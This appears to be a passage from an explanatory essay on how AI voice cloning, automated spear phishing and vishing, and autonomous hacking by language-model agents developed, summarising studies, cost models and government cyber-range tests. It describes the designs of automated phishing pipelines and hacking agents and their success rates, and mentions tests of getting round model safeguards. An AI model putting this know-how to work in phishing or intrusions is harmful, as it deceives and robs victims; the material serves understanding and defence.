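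By the following winter, voice cloning was cheap enough for an individual to use in a political stunt. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of January 23, 2024, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired Paul Carpenter, a magician, to make the recording, according to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). The Concord Monitor reported that Carpenter showed reporters records of a $150 payment to him on January 20. He told NBC News, whose article is in the AI Incident Database, that he had used ElevenLabs and that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1. The service's normal price started at $5 a month.

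Kramer told reporters that he had wanted to "wake up the whole country" to the need for regulation, according to Fortune (2024). He was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls was fined $1 million. The fines and the number of calls reflect the phone network's reach more than any advance in speech synthesis. A laboratory could have cloned a president's voice earlier, but by 2024 a magician could do it in an evening.

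### Can listeners tell?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same commercial service, ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from each person's answers to two prompts. They played the results to 604 people in two experiments. Most of the clips lasted only a few seconds.

In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. The typical listener answered "same person" about 80 per cent of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, every time when both clips were real and from one person, and 11 per cent of the time when the clips were real but from two people chosen because they sounded alike. Since listeners could usually tell similar voices apart, the high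 rate at which they accepted the clones means the clones were good, though imperfect, copies.

The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time, knew that some were artificial, and had to say which. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices; guessing would give 50 per cent. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones.

Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, the typical score was 57 per cent for scripted speech and 77 per cent for unscripted speech, although the unscripted clips were also longer on average. In the main experiment, every listener got the same six clips right. All six were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Barrington and colleagues suggest that someone who doubts a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the conversation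 going.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 speakers with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of audio each. They then removed such clues by editing breaths, noise and obvious faults out of both the real and the cloned recordings. Fifty British listeners labelled 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices as human, which works out at 52 per cent correct overall. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. The difference between clones and real voices was not statistically significant in either test.

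The longer samples and the editing probably both contributed to the difference from the earlier result. Someone who wants to deceive can edit a prepared message, such as the Biden call, in the same way, but can't easily do so in a live conversation.

Artificial voices that were not modelled on a real person were less convincing than clones. Lavan and colleagues also had ElevenLabs generate 40 of these, and listeners labelled only 41 per cent of them as human, compared with 81 per cent of the real voices. They also tested for "hyperrealism", an effect in which people sometimes judge artificial faces to be human more often than real ones. They did not find it in voices overall, though a few clones did sound more real than the people they came from.

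By 2026, people could get a similar result from free software. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned three Mandarin speakers with GPT-SoVITS, an open-source program that needs little computing power. Thirty native speakers heard hundreds of sentences and tried to tell the human ones from the clones. For the better of two kinds of clone, their performance was equivalent to about 55 per cent correct. After listening to labelled examples for 12 minutes, they tried again with new sentences and did not improve significantly. They became more inclined to answer "AI", perhaps because two thirds of the examples were artificial.

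Human speech still differed measurably from both kinds of clone, with stronger rapid changes in loudness, between about 5 and 12 a second. After the training, the listeners' brain activity also differed between human and cloned speech, beginning about 55 milliseconds into the response. Their hearing was registering a difference that they could not yet use in their answers. Longer training might therefore work better, though Yang and colleagues did not test it.

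### Why steady gains feel sudden

Psychologists describe judgments like these with a number called d′ (d-prime). It measures how far apart two kinds of sound are in a listener's perception, compared with the random variation in what the listener hears. When real and cloned clips are equally common and the listener favours neither answer, the chance of a correct judgment is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(d'/2)$$

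where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the running total under a bell curve.

Suppose that clones improve at a steady rate, so that d′ falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The listener is then right 98 per cent of the time, then 93, 84, 69 and 50. The first step lowers the listener's accuracy by less than 5 points and the last by 19. While clones are poor, even a large improvement leaves them easy to spot, but the same improvement later on removes most of the listener's remaining skill. Once d′ reaches 0, listeners can't hear any further progress. Real progress may not have been so even, but the example shows that listeners can rapidly lose the ability to spot clones even if the clones improve gradually.

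Impersonation adds another threshold, because a voice that almost everyone recognises as artificial is useless for it, however much better it is than last year's. As with the GPT models, few people had tried the intermediate systems, most of which existed only in papers and on programmers' websites.

The listening studies fit this account, but they don't prove it. Barrington and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people told real voices from artificial ones with 80 per cent accuracy in 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and 73 per cent in 2024. Their own study found an average of 64 per cent, and Lavan and colleagues found 52 per cent. The overall trend is downward, with no single dramatic drop. However, each study used different voices, clips and software, and the earlier ones did not use the best commercial systems. Playing clones from every year since 2018 to the same listeners would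 show how steep the decline was, but nobody has done this.

The technical scores improved less smoothly. Cloned audiobook voices became much more like the originals between YourTTS and VALL-E, within a year. The improvement was much smaller for accented voices, so people with different accents would have seen the technology become convincing at different times.

The timing of the public's surprise, in January 2023, depended on ElevenLabs opening its service, as ChatGPT had done two months earlier. The limits of hearing cannot explain that timing either. But cheap access would have produced a novelty rather than a scandal if the clones had still been as poor as those of 2018.

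Good clones have also made people more likely to mistake real voices for fakes. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in their first two experiments. Listeners who heard them among the invented voices judged 81 per cent to be human, while those who heard them among clones judged only 62 per cent to be human.

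## When could a machine run a phishing campaign?

Running a phishing campaign involves finding facts about the targets, writing the messages, sending them and learning from the results. Sending is the easy part, and spammers automated it long before language models. By 2016 a program could also write short phishing posts for particular people on Twitter. In 2024 a system built on language models looked people up on the web and wrote each of them a full email, and about half of them clicked the link. Researchers have built software for learning from the results but haven't shown that it makes a campaign more successful.

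Attackers used to have to choose between sending many phishing messages and sending convincing ones. Ordinary phishing sends one message to thousands of people, and few respond. Spear phishing, which tailors a message to one person, works better but takes research. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, explains that this effort protected most people because only the richest and most powerful were worth targeting. A program that personalises messages for a few cents removes that protection, so the price of a message matters as much as its quality.

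### A Twitter experiment in 2016

Automated spear phishing is older than GPT-2. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) presented SNAP_R, a neural network that wrote phishing posts aimed at particular Twitter users. It was an LSTM, the design that transformers later replaced. Seymour and Tully chose Twitter because its users reveal a lot about themselves and don't expect polished grammar or full web addresses, and because programs can easily post there.

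In a pilot, SNAP_R sent 90 posts to people who had used the hashtag #cat. After two days, the click rate was between 30 and 66 per cent. The range is wide because bots also follow links on Twitter, and the researchers could not always tell them from people.

Seymour and Tully then raced SNAP_R against a person for two hours. The person reached about 200 people and got 49 clicks, a rate of about 25 per cent. SNAP_R reached 819 and got 275, about 34 per cent. Bots may have made some of the clicks, however, and Hazell treats the two rates as similar. The person was also copying and pasting messages, not writing a new one for each target. Still, SNAP_R reached about four times as many people in the same time, with a click rate that was no lower.

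SNAP_R automated the research, writing and sending, but only for single short posts on one website, and it took considerable expertise to build. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018) describes the aim as combining the reach of mass phishing with the success rate of spear phishing. A widely cited report, also from 2018, forecast that AI would do this for emails too.

### Language models write the emails

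GPT-3 made it possible to generate whole phishing emails. In 2021, a team at Singapore's Government Technology Agency sent colleagues phishing emails, some written by the team and some written with GPT-3. More people clicked on the GPT-3 ones.

Two years later, Hazell had language models write emails to more than 600 British members of Parliament, though he did not send them. He had GPT-3.5 condense each politician's Wikipedia page into a short biography, which he included in the prompt for the email. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours for the main steps.

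Hazell also compared emails that different models had written to an MP. GPT-3's email could have gone to anyone in Parliament, and it left the sender's name blank. GPT-4's mentioned the MP's languages, earlier work abroad and trade-union family. Hazell judged the emails by reading them, so the comparison shows that GPT-4 used more of the facts, but it doesn't show that more people would have believed its email. MPs are also unusually easy to research, since each has a Wikipedia page.

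In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent phishing emails to four groups, totaling 112 people recruited through a university. Every email offered a Starbucks gift card. The first group, a control, received an existing phishing email. GPT-4 wrote the second group's email. Human experts designed the third group's, following a set of rules for making deceptive messages seem credible and relevant. For the fourth group, the researchers used the same rules to guide GPT-4.

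GPT-4 did much worse than the experts. Between 30 and 44 per cent of people clicked on its email, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for the experts' email. The lower figure in each range counts everyone, and the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up questions, since they may never have seen the email.

Part of the gap came from how the researchers used the model. The experts' email had a logo and named the university, while the email GPT-4 wrote alone did not name it. With expert guidance, GPT-4's rate rose to between 43 and 81 per cent. The researchers estimated that preparing emails for 112 people took 590 minutes for the experts, 127 with GPT-4 and guidance, and 5 with GPT-4 alone.

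GPT-4 did only the writing. Participants had described their hobbies and favourite brands in a survey, and the researchers chose one offer for everyone.

### The 2024 test of a fully automated campaign

A year later, several of the same researchers automated the fact-finding as well. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The participants expected marketing emails and gave their affiliation and field of work. OpenAI's GPT-4o used these details to search the web and write a profile of each person, usually after reading two to five sources. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the profile into an email, and the researchers' program sent it and recorded whether the person clicked the link.

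The table shows the share of people who clicked in each year's experiment.

| Source of the email | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Control (ordinary phishing or spam) | 19–28% | 12% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

In 2024, 88 per cent of the profiles were accurate and useful, 8 per cent described the right person but contained little of use, and 4 per cent described somebody else. When participants explained their decisions, about 40 per cent of those in the two AI groups said the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20 per cent in the expert group.

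The click rate was only two percentage points higher with human help, a difference of less than one person. The researchers changed the text of 48 per cent of the emails in that group, usually by a word or two, and corrected the research in 8 per cent.

Each group had only about 25 people. The percentages work out at 3 clicks out of 26 for the control email, 13 out of 24 for the experts, 14 out of 26 for the AI alone and 14 out of 25 for the AI with help. The control result is too far below the others to be due to chance. The AI and the experts did about equally well, but with groups this small, their true click rates could differ by more than 20 points in either direction.

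The emails also made different offers. The control email advertised a $320 workshop, while the experts' email invited people to apply for research assistant posts, and an AI email might propose a collaboration on the recipient's own subject. People at a university would probably prefer the latter two offers even from an honest sender, so the jump from 12 to 54 per cent doesn't measure what AI adds to phishing. Other groups may also be harder to research or less used to invitations from strangers.

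The experts weren't writing spear phishing in the full sense, because all 24 people in their group got the same email. A formatting mistake may also have raised their score. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link extended through the rest of the text, and 8 of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The difference may be chance, but without the mistake the experts might have scored lower than the AI.

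The click rates in the table are hard to compare across years because the two experiments used different offers and different recruits. Using the lower figures for 2023, the AI's rate rose by 24 points and the experts' fell by 15, although experts had not become worse at phishing. Together, these changes make it look as though AI caught up with human experts in a year.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2024 experiment, makes another doubtful comparison. It compares the 88 per cent of profiles that were good with a figure of 25 per cent from 2023, but the 2023 figure is the share of AI emails whose text needed no changes. That share rose from 25 to 71 per cent. The 2023 ratings are all multiples of 25 per cent, which suggests that the researchers rated only a few emails.

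The automated system did better in 2024 mainly because it researched each person and wrote to them individually, whereas in 2023 GPT-4 wrote one email for a whole group. Newer models and the software around them both made this possible, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The program also recorded who clicked and could use this to adjust later messages, which is the last part of a campaign, but the researchers compared kinds of email and did not measure whether the program improved with practice.

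More recently, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) took Instagram posts from 200 people and found that as few as 10 posts per person were enough for a model to write an email closely tied to that person's life. This worked with commercial models, whose makers can bar criminals from their services, and also with open models, which their makers can't take back once people have downloaded them.

### Does it pay?

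By hand, the researchers in the 2024 study needed about 34 minutes to research and write to one person, in a trial with four targets. The program needed about four cents' worth of computing. To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues used a simple model, which amounts to

$$\text{profit per target} = mpq - wt - C$$

Here *m* is the money from one successful attack, which the researchers set at $136 based on an industry estimate. *p* is the chance that the target clicks, and *q* is the chance that a click leads to payment. The attacker spends *t* hours on the target and could have earned *w* an hour in an ordinary job. *C* covers other costs, which are five cents per email with AI and one cent without. Nobody has good figures for *q*, so the researchers used the rates at which legitimate marketing turns interest into sales. Their low, middle and high values are 0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 per cent.

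With the middle value, an email brings in about $1.70 on average whether AI or an expert wrote it, but the researchers estimate that the expert takes 30 minutes and the AI takes one. Someone who could earn the average US wage of $34.55 an hour would be $31 an hour worse off phishing by the expert's method and $66 better off using the automated system. At the world average wage of $2.25, they would be about $1 an hour better off with the expert's method and $98 better off with the automated system.

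At the US wage, an email is profitable only if it takes less than about three minutes of human work. An attacker who cuts the time from 30 minutes to five still loses money, but one who cuts it from five to two makes a profit. Steady improvements in software could therefore lead to a sudden increase in crime. At the world average wage, the threshold is about 45 minutes, so some criminals could already make a living from handwritten spear phishing. Because the threshold depends on the wage, attackers would not all start using AI at the same time.

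The model's estimate of AI's advantage is probably too high. The researchers allowed half an hour for every expert email, but in the experiment one email served 24 people, which works out to 75 seconds each, hardly more than the AI's one minute. The advantage would return with a larger and more varied group because, as the researchers point out, a single email would not work for such a group. They also allowed 15 minutes for every control email, although a spammer can write one message and send it to thousands. They did not count the time it takes to turn a click into money. Their headline claim, that AI makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, depends on all these assumptions.

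An attacker would also have to build the system first, which the researchers estimated would take 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, or $16,120. To earn this back, the attacker would have to target 9,878 people with the middle value of *q*, 2,832 with the high value, and 45,860 with the low one.

Defenders can use the same models. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 353 of 363 phishing emails as suspicious, and the ten it missed were all ordinary phishing. GPT-4o caught only 15 per cent of the AI emails from the experiment. Screening a thousand emails cost between $3 and $9. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 genuine emails, and a filter that wrongly blocked one genuine email in 20 could easily have done the same.

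### Phone calls

Calls are harder to automate than emails because the program has to interpret what the other person says and reply within moments. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* ("vishing" is short for voice phishing). Their system phoned 240 volunteers and held the conversations without human help.

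The volunteers played employees of an invented company and had some of its confidential information, which 52 per cent of them gave away. The rate was 77 per cent among those given no warning and 33 per cent among those given the strongest one. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The conversation seemed realistic to 68 per cent of the volunteers.

The company did not exist, so the volunteers had nothing to lose by revealing its secrets, and some may have been playing along. Figueiredo and colleagues say their figures do not carry over directly to real life. The effect of the warnings is more informative, because everyone was in the same artificial situation and those who knew more about the danger revealed less.

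In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 4,100 US adults. Participants heard a recording of a scam call or read a transcript, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 per cent said they would or might. The highest figure was 36 per cent, for a caller posing as a relative in distress. The study tested several AI voices, and the best of them scored about as well as human callers.

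What people say in a survey may differ from what they would do. Someone thinking about a recording in a study may be more careful than someone who has just picked up the phone, but answering "might" also has no consequences. On a real call, the scammer could respond to doubts and the victim could hang up.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI calls are dangerous for now mainly because they are cheap, not because they are superhumanly persuasive. They estimate that human callers on US wages would lose money, while several of the AI systems would make a profit. But that profit is only about $1 to $3 an hour before the cost of building the system, so automated calls were much closer to breaking even than automated emails were.

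### Has real crime jumped too?

The experiments show that criminals could use language models for phishing, but there is much less evidence about how they have actually used them. The FBI received about 115,000 complaints of phishing in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, according to the 2024 paper by Heiding and colleagues. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period, so comparing the two years cannot show how much of the increase is due to AI.

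Hazell cites a better-timed figure from the security company Darktrace, which saw a 135 per cent rise in new kinds of deceptive message among its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed it to tools such as ChatGPT. Such a rise would be expected if criminals had taken up chatbots quickly. But the figure covers a very short period, comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and does not by itself show who or what wrote the messages.

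The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately for 2025. It received more than 22,000, with reported losses of $893 million. There is no earlier count, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether AI crime jumped or grew steadily. The figures also cover every kind of AI scam, so the number of people who fell for automated phishing campaigns can't be separated out. The average loss was about $40,000, some 300 times the $136 that Heiding and colleagues assumed for a successful phishing email, so much of the money probably went to larger frauds.

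The count also depends on someone noticing that AI was involved. Victims have little reason to suspect AI when an email is well written, and they may wrongly blame it when a skilled human mimic fools them. Even when criminals did use AI, a complaint can't show whether they would have succeeded without it.

Complaints are also a poor guide to how common scams are. In AP-NORC's survey *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 17 per cent of American adults said that scammers had got money out of them. That is tens of millions of people, but the figure covers their whole lives and scams by any method, and most of them could not say whether a person or a program had written to them.

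## When did language models begin to hack on their own?

In 2023, GPT-3.5 took over a deliberately insecure practice computer without human help, though not reliably. By February 2024, GPT-4 could break into simple test websites, which GPT-3.5 could hardly do. No model completed an attack on an entire simulated company network in British government tests until April 2026. Hacking was the last of the four abilities to appear, at the end of the period from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and most of its progress has come since.

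### What counts as hacking alone

A program hacks autonomously if a person gives it a target and a goal, and it then chooses and carries out every step of the attack itself. Answering questions about computer security is much easier, since a model may be able to describe a weakness that it can't exploit. A model can also assist a penetration tester, someone an organisation pays to break into its systems and report the weak points, but the human still carries out the attack.

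A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to hack on its own. It has to run as an agent, meaning that a short program repeatedly passes its commands to a computer and returns the results, until the attack succeeds or time runs out.

Automated hacking is older than these agents. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven computer systems searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, used those flaws to attack one another and repaired their own copies, without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams and came last. Developers had spent years building program analysis methods into the seven systems, none of which contained a language model. The systems worked on programs for a simplified operating system that DARPA had created for the contest.

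### Testing assistants in 2023

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard as advisers to a human tester. They took 13 practice targets from websites that train penetration testers and divided the known route through each one into steps, 182 in all. The chatbots proposed what to do. A professional tester followed their instructions exactly, even when the instructions were plainly wrong, and reported back what happened.

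| | GPT-3.5 | Bard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole targets (of 13) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Steps on easy targets (of 77) | 24 | 29 | 55 |
| Steps on medium targets (of 71) | 13 | 16 | 30 |
| Steps on hard targets (of 34) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All steps (of 182) | 42 | 50 | 95 |

GPT-4 broke into five times as many targets as GPT-3.5 but completed only 2.3 times as many steps. On the two hard targets, GPT-4 completed twice as many steps as GPT-3.5, but neither model broke in, so they score the same there if only successful break-ins are counted.

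The models failed most often because they lost track of what they had already found. Deng and colleagues wrote a program that keeps an outline of the whole test up to date for the model. They completed 59 per cent more steps with it than with GPT-4 alone. The program also came 24th out of 248 teams in a hacking contest. A person still had to carry out the commands.

In *Getting pwn'd by AI* (2023), Happe and Cito connected GPT-3.5 directly to a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, with no person in between. The model started with an ordinary user's account and had to gain full control. Happe and Cito wrote that it did so "routinely", but the sequel, *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), describes the same successes as occasional. Individual runs varied a lot, which may explain the different wording. GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete a small attack alone, so models had some of this ability before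 GPT-4.

### GPT-4 and the 15 websites

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) shows the sharpest contrast between the two models. The researchers built test websites with 15 different security flaws, kept them off the public internet, and set a goal for each, such as stealing private user information. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The GPT agents could use a web browser, run commands and read six public documents about attacks on websites. The researchers encouraged them to be creative and keep trying, but did not tell them which flaw a site had. Each model had five attempts per flaw, each lasting up to ten minutes, and a flaw counted as exploited if any attempt worked.

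GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws, or 73 per cent. GPT-3.5 exploited one, or 7 per cent, and the open models exploited none. GPT-4's success varied greatly with the difficulty rating the researchers had given each flaw.

| Difficulty | Flaws GPT-4 exploited at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 4 | 17 of 20 |
| Medium | 5 of 6 | 13 of 30 |
| Hard | 2 of 5 | 2 of 25 |
| All | 11 of 15 | 32 of 75 |

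Repeated attempts make an unreliable agent look better. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of five works is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^5$$

Fang and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, arguing that an attacker has to succeed only once. Under this scoring, an agent that succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts has a 23 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw, and one that succeeds on 20 per cent has a 67 per cent chance. GPT-4 exploited 11 flaws, three of them in only one of five attempts. The scoring did not create the gap between the models, since GPT-4 succeeded on 43 per cent of single attempts and GPT-3.5 on about 3 per cent.

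The test also covered only 15 flaws. If they were a random sample of similar flaws, GPT-4's true success rate with five attempts could be from about 48 to 89 per cent, and GPT-3.5's from about 1 to 30 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so GPT-4 was almost certainly better on sites like these. But a model that exploited none of the 15 could still have a true rate of up to about 20 per cent, so we can't conclude from the test that GPT-3.5 was better than the open models.

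Fang and colleagues describe the results as a "scaling law", but the data don't support that. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and the most capable open model, OpenChat 3.5, was among the smallest, with 7 billion parameters. OpenChat had some real ability despite its score of zero. It attempted the right kind of attack 25 per cent of the time, but never finished one because it could not adjust when the site responded.

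GPT-4's lead also depended on the documents and detailed instructions it was given. Without them, it exploited only 2 of the 15 flaws (13 per cent), close to what GPT-3.5 managed with them. Someone who had tested GPT-4 only without this help would have seen almost no jump. The setup took only 85 lines of code and used tools for building agents that OpenAI had released in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4.

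GPT-4's 73 per cent success rate on the test sites doesn't apply to websites in general, because every test site contained a flaw and real websites may not. The researchers also ran their agent on about 50 real sites that looked old and neglected, and it found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. Nobody knows how many of the other sites had flaws, so GPT-4 didn't necessarily miss any.

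Within days, Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who used to test websites himself, criticised the experiment in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He objected that Fang and colleagues had not compared GPT-4 with the automatic tools that testers already used, some of which could exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs. They also kept their instructions and the details of the sites private, so nobody could judge how realistic the test was. He is right that without a comparison with existing tools, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 gave attackers anything new. It still shows a difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, since both models were tested on the same sites.

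Fang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $9.81 per successful attack, compared with about $80 for a human analyst. The human figure is a rough guess based on an assumed five attempts of 20 minutes each.

### Published flaws

Two months later, the same team moved from test sites to flaws in real software. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) tested agents on 15 publicly known flaws, reproduced in isolated copies of the software. Such flaws are dangerous because many organisations take a while to install the fix. Given the official description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) within five attempts. It succeeded on 40 per cent of single attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none.

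Without the descriptions, GPT-4's score fell to 7 per cent. It identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of them. A successful attack required both steps, so the score doesn't show how often GPT-4 completed the first.

Fang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability" but said this needed more investigation. Two automatic security scanners also scored zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws, and the scanners cannot carry out an attack by themselves.

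Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, again disagreed with the conclusions, and noted that most of the 15 flaws were common types in open-source web software. The agent could also search the web. Fang and colleagues point out that many official descriptions give no step-by-step instructions, but the agent may have found instructions for some flaws elsewhere. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could turn published information into a working attack, but much weaker evidence that it could discover flaws.

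Later in 2024, researchers reported that a team of agents could exploit some flaws that nobody had described to it. A single agent struggled to plan far ahead and to explore many possible flaws, according to the abstract that Schneier posted in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*.

### From single flaws to whole networks

Harder tests soon showed the models' limits. Cybench, a benchmark released in August 2024, consists of 40 tasks from hacking contests for people. The best models of the time solved only tasks that human teams had finished within 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken a team almost 25 hours.

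In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which revived the idea of the 2016 contest, this time using language models. Seven systems tried to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real, widely used software. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't known about. The systems combined language models with older methods of program analysis and were built for defence, so the contest did not show what a model could do to a live network.

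The longest series of comparable results comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Models' success rate on its apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

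AISI's figure for 2023 seems to conflict with the 73 per cent that Fang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 weeks after that year ended. The main reason is probably that their test websites were easier to hack, though giving GPT-4 five attempts at each flaw also helped. The apparent date of a breakthrough therefore depends heavily on the test.

Open models also improved. In AISI's tests, they trailed the best commercial models by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. Better methods explain part of the change. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) had two small open models try to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account, the same kind of task GPT-3.5 had faced in 2023. The models succeeded 8 per cent of the time with a basic agent program and 67 per cent with hints and a better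 program, matching OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o when it was given hints. These models were newer than the ones Fang and colleagues tested, but the result suggests that poor setups caused some of the zero scores in 2024.

Each of these tasks involves one flaw or one machine. A real intruder usually has to move through many machines, and a single failure can end the attack. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

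In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview also took over a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

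These networks were small and weakly defended, and AISI gave the models a starting position inside them. No defenders watched for intruders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected company networks once it had access, but that the tests did not show how well it would do against good defences.

### The hardest network

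AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A run typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models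 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). To succeed, the models had to run experiments and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion.
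- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking in through the outer machines. They still had no login details.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

The error seriously weakens the claim that the models broke in from outside, because they skipped that step, but it matters less for what they did afterwards. AISI plans to correct the error and to test models from both inside and outside the network. The models had no internet access, which made the test harder than a real attack in that respect.

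People who use the public versions also have to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points are fair, and the absence of defenders is probably the most important limit on the result, since an alert team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour run.

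### Does the rise look gradual when partial progress counts?

No model before Mythos Preview completed a takeover of The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps completed rose much less abruptly, from 16 of 32 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, to 22 for Mythos Preview. Counting only complete takeovers would have missed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack.

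The number of completed steps is an imperfect measure of ability because the steps differ in difficulty and come in a fixed order. A model that gets stuck early can't attempt later steps that it might be able to do. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems of Cooling Tower, which is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about how well it could attack the equipment. Models also got further when AISI let them process more text, so when a model first finishes depends partly on how much text it is allowed to process.

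The results for Zero Energy look even more abrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The published results do not show how far Sol got, so it may have failed at the first obstacle or at the last. A broader test of the same two models shows a smaller change, though still a large one for a single generation. The security company Irregular gave them 226 challenges of varying difficulty on real systems, and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Sol solved 34 (15 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent).

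Other evidence from 2026 also fits the view that models succeeded partially before they succeeded completely. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), published in June, found that the leading models could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but their results varied a lot from run to run and they struggled with long sequences of steps after first getting in. By December, the Astra models could complete a long sequence every time, at least on one undefended network.

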